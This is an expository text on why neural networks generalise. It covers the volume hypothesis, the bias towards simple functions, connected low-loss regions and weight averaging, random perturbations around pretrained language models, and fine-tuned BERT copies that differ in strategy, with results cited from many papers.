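The model fits the wrong label exactly in all three cases, but that label does less harm as the number of weights grows. The harm shrinks only because the weights are the smallest that fit. The larger models also have perfect fits with enormous weights and errors, so explaining double descent still requires explaining how training avoids them.

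### The share of weight space

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) argued that gradient descent contributes little to generalisation. According to their volume hypothesis, perfect fits that generalise well take up much more of the weight space than those that don't, so almost any method that finds a perfect fit will probably find a good one.

An architecture can favour some functions before any training. If the coefficient on an input is a single weight, drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.1 and 0.1 with probability 10%. If it is the product of two such weights, the probability is 33%, and with three it is 60%. Multiplying more weights leaves the range of possible coefficients unchanged, but functions whose output barely depends on the input take up a larger share of the weight space.

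*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume, so differences in volume can be enormous when a network has many weights. The paper also reports that minima from training on deliberately wrong labels had much smaller volumes, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis doesn't require each good minimum to be flat, because many small regions can add up to a large volume.

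Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a method they call Guess & Check. They drew every weight of a network at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network labelled all the training images correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with just over 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, using between 2 and 32 training images. Some perfect fits generalize badly, since Chiang and colleagues could make the network fit its training images and misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD.

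Chiang and colleagues made that comparison only between networks with a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They acknowledged that without this grouping SGD did much better, because most guessed networks had a higher loss. They also got similar results on larger training sets with other gradient-free methods, but those methods search step by step, so they do not measure volume.

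### Where guessing falls short

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They collected 2,000 LeNets from each method, all of which correctly labelled the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images, and the guessed networks averaged 82.8%. Such large weights produce large output scores, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every training image is right, and SGD practically stops. When SGD started from smaller, standard weights, it reached 96.3%. Smaller weights did not help guessing, because rescaling a layer in these networks doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

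Guessing would give 50% accuracy if the architecture contributed nothing, so 82.8% after 16 images is impressive. But the error was 3.7% with SGD, compared with 17.2% with guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SGD's bias is secondary. Greater width improved the networks trained with SGD but made little difference to the guessed ones. Greater depth harmed both about equally, so Peleg and Hein attributed that effect to the architecture.

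Guessing weights at random becomes impractical with more data. Coin flips would match 32 two-class labels about once in four billion tries, and each further image halves the odds. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) avoided this problem in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* by using the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics. The algorithm changes a few weights at a time and adds a penalty to each combination of training and test accuracy it visits, which makes it less likely to return there. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how much of the weight space each one occupies.

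They used networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so that they could measure volume by counting weight settings. The table shows the test accuracy of their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a set of pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Training images | MNIST: typical random fit | MNIST: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST: typical random fit | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent |
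|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On both datasets, the gap narrowed as the training data grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's contribution becomes more visible as data grow. They offer this as a way to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and estimated volumes with techniques from molecular simulation. In many of their tasks, the typical network with low training loss did at least as well on new data as one trained with SGD.

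The narrowing is less clear if one counts errors. With 30 MNIST images, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The advantage Yang and colleagues found was also larger in narrower networks, and in one case it disappeared in wide ones, whereas engineers usually get better results by making networks wider. So the trend may not extend to the networks people use. Some of Pakman and colleagues' runs took over three weeks with only 600 images, so nobody can check this directly at a realistic scale.

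### Why a small explanation can win

Madhow and Wang's proof in *Deep lifts* (2026) shows how random perfect fits can generalise even in a large network. If a small network w neurons wide can produce the right answers, a larger network W neurons wide and D layers deep can contain a copy of it. Making the copy means fixing the weights that feed its w neurons, about wW in each layer. The weights feeding the other neurons can take any values, as long as those neurons do not affect the copy or the output. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the copy constrains about 100,000 of the roughly 10 million weights.

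Each constrained weight reduces the volume of such copies by some factor q, so they fill a share of about q^(−wWD) of the weight space. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits n random training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The bad perfect fits therefore shrink as the data grow, while the hidden copies go on fitting. The copies dominate once εn is well above wWD ln q, so the error of a typical perfect fit is at most about

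wWD ln q / n.

Earlier proofs of this kind mostly required weights from a fixed list of values. With continuous weights, the copy has to keep working when its weights change slightly, and this adds a factor of up to about the small network's depth, through ln q. The theorem shows that a random choice among perfect fits can favour good ones without help from an optimizer, but it needs a lot of data. In the example, the bound is uninformative until there are well over 100,000 training images, far more than CIFAR-10 has. Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, but the error bound is then roughly the width W times the fraction of wrong labels. For a width of 1,000, this is useful only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

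Other results depend on the architecture and have not yet been reconciled. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, which corresponds to a network without nonlinear functions, guessed fits generalise worse as width grows and better as depth grows. Peleg and Hein, however, had found that depth harmed their guessed networks.

### A measured bias towards simple functions

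The volume explanation is incomplete without knowing which functions get the large shares. Mingard and colleagues measured this in a setting small enough to study in detail, using networks that took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and answered 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations, so each function is a string of 128 binary digits, and there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). They scored a function's complexity K by how short a standard compression method could make its string. The string for "always answer 0" compresses very well, while a random string hardly compresses at all.

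They then drew 100 million random settings of the weights for a network with ten layers and 40 neurons in each hidden layer. The probability of getting a particular function of complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K. The two effects cancel, so random weights are about as likely to produce a simple function as a complicated one, even though far more functions are complicated. For example, about a million functions have K = 20, each with a probability of around one in a million, and about a trillion have K = 40, each with a probability of around one in a trillion.

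Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias matters by weakening it. They used networks with the nonlinear function tanh, which compute more complicated functions when their starting weights are drawn from a wider distribution. When they raised the standard deviation setting from 1 to 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this advantage was too small to offset the much larger number of complicated functions. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The network with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple tasks, and both did badly on very complicated ones. Choosing uniformly at random among all functions that fit the training data was no better than chance on any task.

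A wider distribution also changes where SGD starts, and Peleg and Hein showed that the starting point alone can matter a great deal. The stronger evidence is therefore a prediction that Mingard and colleagues made using only random networks. They multiplied the share of weight space at each level of complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error ε fits m training examples. The result closely matched how often SGD ended at functions of each complexity, for several tasks and training set sizes.

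For real images, the evidence is indirect. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution again made untrained networks more complicated and trained ones less accurate. But these systems were too big for the full calculation, so the researchers argue from the resemblance to the small case. *Neural Redshift*, a study of untrained networks by Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, also attributes much of the bias to the architecture, and that bias likewise depends on the choice of architecture.

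Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of why some do better than others. The LeNet results fit this distinction well, since the architecture was enough to get from 50% to about 83% and SGD added the rest. They also expect that SGD enables networks to learn features, and that much of the recent progress of large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases of the optimizer beyond the initial preference for simplicity. That is a reason for caution when using volume or simplicity to argue about the goals of future AI systems.

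### Why the data have to cooperate

No bias helps on every task. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible task. In the seven-input setting, training reveals the answers for 64 inputs and leaves 2^64 ways to fill in the rest. For any unseen input, exactly half of these have the answer 0 and half have the answer 1, so any prediction is right in half of the cases.

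A preference for simple functions therefore works only if the tasks people care about are unusually simple, as classifying photographs and handwritten digits seems to be. Random labels are a typical draw from all possible tasks, and every method trained on them fails equally on new images. In the linear example, the better solution also depends on the task. The smallest solution, (1, 2), may be a good guess if both inputs matter, but the product model's choice is better if only the second input matters.

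What counts as simple also depends on the architecture. If someone rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same way, a fully connected network with random starting weights would learn just as well, because it treats all pixels alike. A convolutional network would lose its advantage, which comes from detecting patterns among neighbouring pixels. That advantage probably explains much of why Inception beat the fully connected network by over 30 percentage points on CIFAR-10, although both fitted the training data perfectly.

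### Whether this needs a new theory

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that existing theory explains these results. The older advice was to restrict a model to a small set of functions. Wilson recommends allowing a very flexible set with a "soft inductive bias", meaning a preference for simpler functions that does not rule out complicated ones. Such a model can fit random labels but still learns a simple function when one fits the data. Wilson argues that double descent and the harmless fitting of noise also occur in other kinds of models, and that long-standing generalisation bounds can account for them.

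One of these bounds takes only a few lines to derive. Before seeing the data, give every function f a probability P(f), with higher probabilities for simpler functions. A function whose true error is above ε fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Allowing each function a share δP(f) of the total risk δ of being misled gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every perfect fit f,

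error of f ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If 1,000 bits are enough to describe f, its probability might be 2^(−1,000), and with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 its error would then be at most 1.4%. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it uninformative. The bound depends on the complexity of the function that training found, not on the number of weights or the range of functions training could have found. It is therefore consistent with the same network generalising on true labels and memorising random ones.

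Wilson's argument convincingly answers the random-label puzzle, but the bound applies only after training has found a function with a high P(f). Explaining why training finds one still requires the implicit bias of the optimizer, the unequal shares of weight space, or both, and the evidence that separates these explanations comes from small networks. Wilson also accepts that deep learning is unusual in that networks learn their own representations of the data, a single kind of model works on a wide range of problems, and separately trained networks can often be joined by paths along which the loss stays low.

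## Connected low-loss regions and the surroundings of pretrained models

Training the same architecture twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, produces two networks that both fit the data well but have very different weights. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found a path between two such networks that avoids the region of high error on the straight line between them. For the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, test error halfway along the straight line reached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Until 2018, the high error along such lines made it natural to assume that each network had found the bottom of its own valley.

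### Paths around the barrier

Garipov and colleagues looked for a path with a single bend, which runs straight from the first network to some point θ and then straight on to the second network. They kept the two ends fixed and trained θ. Each step picks a random point on the path, computes the gradient of the loss there and moves θ so that the loss at that point falls. Over many steps this minimises the average loss along the path,

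∫ L(φ(t)) dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where φ(t) is the point reached at time t. One bend was enough. For several architectures, the training loss and the test error stayed nearly constant all the way.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same thing with a method chemists use to find how a molecule changes shape. They placed a chain of points between two trained networks and moved each point downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points could not all slide to the ends. Where the loss between two neighbouring points was still high, they added more points.

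In the deep networks tested, the test error rose along the path by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. In one DenseNet, the training loss rose from 0.0008 at the ends of the path to 0.0046 at its highest point, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Shallow, narrow networks tended to have higher barriers. On CIFAR-10, the error rose by 2.2 points in the narrowest network with one convolutional layer and by 0.2 in the deepest DenseNet.

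The networks along a path make different predictions. Garipov and colleagues found that combining the predictions of a trained network with those of a network 40% of the way along the path worked as well as combining those of the two separately trained endpoints. Rescaled copies of one network would have made identical predictions, so combining them would not have helped. In an early practical use of this result, they collected several different networks from the low-loss region around one trained network by raising and lowering the learning rate in short cycles. Combining these networks cut the error of a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 0.56 points after only five more passes through the data.

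So the low-loss networks seem to form one winding, connected region rather than separate valleys. But both searches start from two trained networks, so the paths show the shape of the region that training reaches, not how training gets there. A single search by Draxler and colleagues also took about as much computation as training one network.

### Swapping two neurons

Some of the barrier on the straight line has a trivial source, which we can see in a network with two hidden neurons. The hidden neurons are ReLUs without biases, and the network should return the absolute value of its single input x. The training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with the answer 1, and the loss is the average of half the squared errors.

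In one perfect fit, the first neuron has an input weight of 1, the second has an input weight of −1, and both output weights are 1. The first neuron then responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. Swapping the neurons gives a second perfect fit, with input weights −1 and 1, which computes the same function. But halfway between the two fits, both input weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input and the loss is ½.

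Anyone who knows that the neurons have traded places can put the second network's neurons back in the original order, and the barrier vanishes because the two networks are now identical. The same is possible in any layer of a larger network. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, W the layer's weights, b its biases and σ the nonlinear function, then

σ(Wz + b) = Pᵀσ(PWz + Pb),

as *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) sets out. The next layer can absorb Pᵀ into its own weights, so the outputs do not change. A layer of 200 neurons has about 10^375 orderings, and two training runs have no reason to arrive at the same one.

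Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that two networks trained by SGD will usually have no loss barrier on the straight line between them once the hidden units of one are suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues then developed Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding such a reordering. It removed the barrier between two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, according to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023).

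Finding a reordering for each pair of networks does not mean that all of them fit into one basin at once, because the reordering that lines network A up with B may not line it up with C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence is all about pairs. It also reports that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, so networks that are wide enough may all fit into one basin. A single reordering also lined up two networks at every stage of their training, which would be surprising if the match were an accident of the final weights.

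### What a spare neuron makes possible

In the two-neuron network, a curved path doesn't remove the barrier. The first neuron's input weight must go from 1 to −1, so at some point it is 0 and that neuron outputs 0. The other neuron can respond to x = 1 or to x = −1 but not to both, so the network's output is wrong by 1 on one of these inputs and the loss is at least ¼.

Draxler and colleagues describe how an extra neuron solves this problem in a similar small network. Add a third neuron with an output weight of 0. The two original neurons can then trade places without any rise in loss:

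1. Set the spare neuron's input weight to 1. This has no effect, because its output weight is 0.
2. Shift the output weight gradually from the first neuron to the spare one, keeping the sum at 1.
3. The first neuron now has no influence, so change its input weight to −1.
4. Shift the second neuron's output weight to the first neuron in the same way.
5. Change the second neuron's input weight to 1.
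6. Shift the spare neuron's output weight to the second neuron.

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, used this kind of manoeuvre to prove that the weight settings with a loss below any chosen level form a single connected region. The theorem covers fully connected networks whose first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, where N is the number of training examples. For example, any two such networks with a loss of at most 0.1 are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds 0.1. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowered the requirement to N + 1 neurons. The later layers must get narrower towards the output, and the nonlinear function must be strictly increasing, which excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows a "leaky" version that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

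With exactly N neurons, where N is the number of training examples, the same kind of network has no bad valleys, but it can have several equally good ones that are not connected. Nguyen proves this for networks with one hidden layer by swapping two neurons. The outputs of the hidden neurons on the training examples form a square matrix, with one row per example and one column per neuron. If the required answers are varied enough, a perfect fit is possible only when the determinant of this matrix is not zero. Swapping two neurons swaps two columns, which reverses the determinant's sign (from 1 to −1 in the two-neuron network). Any continuous path between the two fits must therefore pass through a point where the determinant is zero and no perfect fit exists.

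The two branches of the hyperbola in the two-weight example are separate for a similar reason, since w₁ is positive on one and negative on the other. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in linear networks with invertible weight matrices and at least two neurons per layer, reordering neurons is enough to connect all the perfect fits. This works because swapping two neurons can always make the needed change of sign.

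Nguyen's condition requires a much wider first layer than networks have in practice. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that layer would need 50,001 neurons. Draxler and colleagues found their paths in much narrower networks, which were also convolutional, a type the theorem does not cover. The proof that N neurons can be too few is just as far from practice, because it needs at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten outputs. The theorem shows that connected regions are possible and why extra neurons help, but the evidence for ordinary networks is still experimental.

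A path of low training loss between two networks does not show that they have learned the same thing. Where the theorem applies, such paths connect all perfect fits, including those that memorise the training data and fail on new images.

### Straight lines and weight averaging

If two networks share the early part of their training, a straight line between them stays at low loss without any reordering of their neurons. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two trained copies. They counted the copies as connected if the error along the line rose less than two percentage points above the average of the copies' own errors.

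When the copies shared only their random starting weights, the error in the middle rose to the level of guessing in every network except a small one for MNIST. Copies made after some training ended up in the same basin. This took 2,000 steps, or 3% of training, for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and about 20% of training for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, but the results did not change when Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a full-length run after the split. Something in early training determines which basin the network will end up in, and after that the random order of the data no longer changes the basin.

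This also affects how far engineers can shrink a network. In one method, they train a network, delete its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at an earlier step and train again. When Frankle and colleagues kept 16.8% of ResNet-20's weights and reset them to their random initial values, the retrained network was 3.2 points less accurate than the full one. It matched the full network's accuracy when they instead reset the weights to a slightly later step, from which separately trained copies of the shrunken network end up in the same basin.

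The main practical use of straight-line connections is weight averaging. The average of two networks is the midpoint of the line between them, which is usually a useless network if the two are unrelated, like the two-neuron network that outputs 0 for everything. Within a basin, the average can be better than any of the networks averaged. Near the bottom of the basin, the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from the bottom. If ten networks are scattered independently around the bottom, the squared distance of their average from it is typically a tenth of that of the individual networks, and so is the extra loss.

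In 2018 Izmailov and colleagues averaged weights from several points late in a single run. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues averaged copies of a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned with different settings, and called the result a model soup. Such copies share far more than 3% of their training, so one would expect them to lie in the same basin. *Model Merging* (2026) treats this kind of connection as one of the foundations for combining trained models. An averaged network takes no more compute to run than a single network, unlike an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks.

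### What surrounds a pretrained language model

In large language models, the region around the pretrained weights matters more than the paths between separate runs, because few organisations pretrain the same model twice but many fine-tune it. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that this region looks like a basin. When they moved a model's weights in a random direction, its performance barely changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Fine-tuning for mathematics or coding created smaller basins inside the large one. Moving the weights in the worst directions is much more damaging than moving them in random ones, so a basin that looks wide in random directions may be narrow in others.

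Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, a paper of March 2026, looked at performance on individual tasks and found a less uniform picture. They took Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights and added a small random number to every weight. They repeated this 1,000 times per model and tested each altered model on mathematical reasoning problems. They define the solution density as the probability that a random change improves the score by at least some margin m,

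δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score and each entry of ε is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005. The density rose steadily with model size for every margin they tried. The smallest models sat near a local peak of accuracy, where almost any change made them worse. The large ones were surrounded by versions that did better, which Gan and Isola call a thicket.

A minimum of the pretraining loss can have many models around it that are better at particular tasks, because pretraining minimises an average over many tasks. Suppose a single weight w serves two tasks, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The average is lowest at w = 0, yet any small move away from 0 improves one task and harms the other. Gan and Isola found this pattern in 500 altered models tested on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The models were specialists,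 and the larger the original model, the less a good rank on one task predicted the rank on another.

A rough calculation shows what the density depends on. Let g be the gradient of one task's loss at the pretrained weights, T the sum of its Hessian's eigenvalues and σ the size of the noise. A random change then alters the loss by about

σ‖g‖z + ½σ²T,

where z is a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term helps as often as it harms, and the second is a penalty for curvature. Say σ‖g‖ is 0.1 and the aim is to lower the loss by 0.05. With a curvature penalty of 0.05, about 16% of random changes succeed, while with a penalty of 0.25 only about 0.1% do. Accuracy is less smooth than a loss, so this is only a guide. But it suggests that a thicket needs no special hidden experts, only a task on which the model still has room to improve and a landscape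 flat enough for the noise to do little damage.

Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method. They generate thousands of randomly altered versions of a model, test them on a small set of problems, and answer each new question by a vote among the best 50. The method uses no gradients and can run all the versions at the same time. With 200 processors, it took 3.2 minutes to bring OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to 70% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver builds a target number from given ones. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, with the same amount of training computation. It failed on networks without pretraining and on the very small GPT-2.

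Much of this success comes from the vote. The reinforcement learning methods answered each question once, and when they voted over 50 answers instead, they reached about 79% on the Countdown test. The best single version did much worse than the 50 together. Some of the improvement was also only a change in format. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model got 19.0% of the questions right only because its answers were now in the required format, and 12.3% because it solved problems it had previously got wrong.

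### The same gains with frozen weights

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that the gains do not depend on changing the weights. They first ran Gan and Isola's code and got similar accuracies. They then altered less and less of the model, and found that random changes to just one block (one of the repeated groups of layers that make up a Transformer) produced much of the improvement.

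Finally, Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the scores that a language model gives each possible next token. In these tests, the model outputs the token with the highest score. Each version of the model had its own list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, which stayed the same for every question and every step of an answer. One version might slightly favour "therefore" and another "so". Selection and voting then worked as before.

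They tested several methods on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Model soup | 62.0% |
| Random weight changes, 1,000 tries, selection and vote | 74.7% |
| Original model, 50 randomly sampled answers and vote | 77.7% |
| Random weight changes, 5,000 tries, selection and vote | 80.7% |
| Random output biases, 1,000 tries, selection and vote | 81.3% |

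In a fair comparison, with equal numbers of tries, output biases reach 81.3% and weight changes 74.7%, but this lead nearly disappears when weight changes get five times as many tries. With 5,000 tries for each method, the difference was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output biases were better in three of the others and worse in three.

All the versions with output biases have identical weights, so experts in the surrounding weight space cannot be the source of their gains. Variety and voting explain most of the gains. If 30% of the versions agree on the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the vote is correct, although a single version would be right only 30% of the time. Sampling varied answers from the unchanged model and voting on them has the same effect, which is why it did so well without selection. Selection adds more in weak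 models, whose unfiltered answers are often too poor for voting to produce the right one. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 got at most 34.3% with sampling and voting, and 37.4% with selected weight changes.

Gan and Isola inferred the geometry from the gains, but this inference no longer works, since the same gains appear where the geometry plays no part. Their density measurement does not depend on it, because they counted individual altered models before any voting. Dufour and colleagues did not show that this count was wrong or that it stops growing with model size. Their language experiments end at 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found that the density kept rising up to 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues also acknowledge that useful structure around the weights may exist.

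One of Dufour and colleagues' arguments also may not apply at the noise level of 0.005, where Gan and Isola measured density. They show that a small weight change acts mostly like a simple shift in the output scores. A linear approximation predicted 89.7% of the changes in the chosen token at a noise level of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. If Gan and Isola's models behave like the one Dufour and colleagues tested, the approximation would miss most of these changes at 0.005.

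The results on images are harder to reconcile with the thicket account. Dufour and colleagues made random changes to a vision model with 6.7 billion weights and retrained only its final classifier each time. If the model's surroundings contained experts for unusual kinds of images, some of the changed models should have done clearly better on those images, but the gain was at most one point. Adding biases to the outputs gained five to six points, mostly by correcting how often the model predicted each class.

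### One constant push per layer

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić asked how much fine-tuning has to change a model. They froze a model and trained one vector for each layer, which they added to the layer's output. Because the vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from computations the frozen model could already do.

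Over 17 tasks and 18 language models, the vectors raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small correction to each weight matrix, reached 0.745, but on one model it trained 9.2 million numbers compared with 0.04 million for the vectors. Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718, which suggests that the training settings did not suit it, so the comparison with LoRA is more informative. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models had already gained the abilities these tasks need during pretraining, and that a constant shift is enough to bring them out.

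The push works only if the model has already learned something relevant to the task in pretraining. After OLMo-2-7B had been pretrained on 9 billion tokens, the push raised its accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining had reached 105 billion tokens.

The vectors that produce a given behaviour, such as answering in French, form a region that is narrow in length but wider in direction. Gröger and colleagues could turn a trained vector by up to 34 degrees, or multiply it by anything from 0.80 to 1.34, and typically keep at least 90% of its effect. When they trained vectors for the same behaviour twice and moved in a straight line from one result to the other, the point with the weakest effect they measured still kept 99% of it in the median case. The two runs share all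 the other weights, which are frozen, so this fits what Frankle and colleagues found for copies that split late in training.

They use these regions to explain thickets. On this account, a random weight change improves a behaviour when it moves the model into the right region, so wider regions should produce more improvements. They made 300 random changes per model at several noise levels, kept the 20 best and tested those one at a time on fresh examples, without voting. They found a version that still did better in 17% of cases in the quarter with the widest regions, and in none in the quarter with the narrowest. Within the eight models where the search succeeded, the rank correlation between a region's width and the share of successful versions was 0.43.

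This is direct evidence that some altered models are better on their own, which the experiments with output biases neither showed nor excluded. But on GSM8K, an average of only about a fifth of each model's 20 selected versions kept their advantage, and for six of the 18 models none did. Luck in the selection test would lead to many versions being selected that are no better than the rest. If 1,000 versions all had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, the best of them would still score about 71% on a test of 200 questions. Better models exist near the pretrained weights, but in models of this size they are sparser than the word "thicket" suggests, and voting over varied answers accounts for most of the gains that first drew attention to them.

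## Networks with equal loss that compute and behave differently

Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly and still disagree about new inputs. Take a model with two weights that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose the two inputs are always equal in the training data. With one training example, x₁ = x₂ = 1 with answer 1, and half the squared error as the penalty, the loss is

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

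Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give zero loss. The first model uses only x₁ and the second only x₂, so their outputs differ only when x₁ and x₂ differ. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

As in the earlier linear example, the starting weights determine which perfect fit gradient descent reaches. Starting from (0.3, −0.3), it ends at (0.8, 0.2), which relies mostly on x₁. Starting from (−0.3, 0.3), it ends at (0.2, 0.8), which relies mostly on x₂.

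### One hundred copies of a language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar effect in BERT. They fine-tuned the model 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

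All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary sentence pairs kept out of training. They also mostly agreed on individual pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, 6,526 were labeled correctly by all 100 copies and 526 by none, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

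The copies performed fairly consistently in five of HANS's six broad categories. Nearly all were right when the shortcut gave the right answer, and all of them failed on passive sentences. Even the best copy was right only 4% of the time on pairs such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", where the first does not imply the second.

Small differences in ordinary test scores are unlikely to show which copies have learned more syntax. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base, the version McCoy and colleagues used, on a different sentence-pair task. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that the true accuracies varied by only 0.21 points and that the rest came from the limited number of test examples. The 15% of runs that did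 best on one set of examples were only 0.09 points better than average on another. The larger BERT had a much higher estimated true variation of 2.08 points, so copies can also differ noticeably on ordinary data.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima, so which one a model reaches is essentially arbitrary, though they did not examine the landscape itself. As remedies, they propose training data that cover more kinds of sentences, or models with stronger inductive biases.

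### Basins that match strategies

In 2022, Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 copies by their accuracy on the sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails, and separately by which copies shared a basin. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the two methods gave essentially the same groups. One group used syntax, and the other treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

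It is surprising that the copies ended up in different basins, because they all started from the same pretrained weights. The barriers between copies could be used to tell their strategies apart, but the curvature around each copy could not. When Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 50 fine-tuned copies of BERT, sharpness had almost no correlation with accuracy on trick sentences.

Lubana and colleagues also found, in 2023, that networks in different basins rely on different strategies. But a loss barrier can separate two copies of a network that differ only in the order of their neurons, and such copies use the same strategy. This should seldom happen with fine-tuned copies of one model, because they inherit the order of their neurons from pretraining.

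In principle, researchers can use this to test a new copy of BERT without trick sentences. If they know how one copy handles swapped subjects and objects, they can measure the loss on ordinary sentence pairs along the straight line from that copy to the new one. A barrier suggests that the new copy uses another strategy. But the barrier does not show how the strategies differ. To find that out, someone first had to think of testing copies from both basins on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

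The lack of a loss barrier between two networks is also weak evidence that they work alike. In the two-input model, the loss is zero along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), although the models at its ends use different inputs. The curvature doesn't distinguish them either, because all four entries of the Hessian are 1 everywhere.

### Equal loss, unequal features

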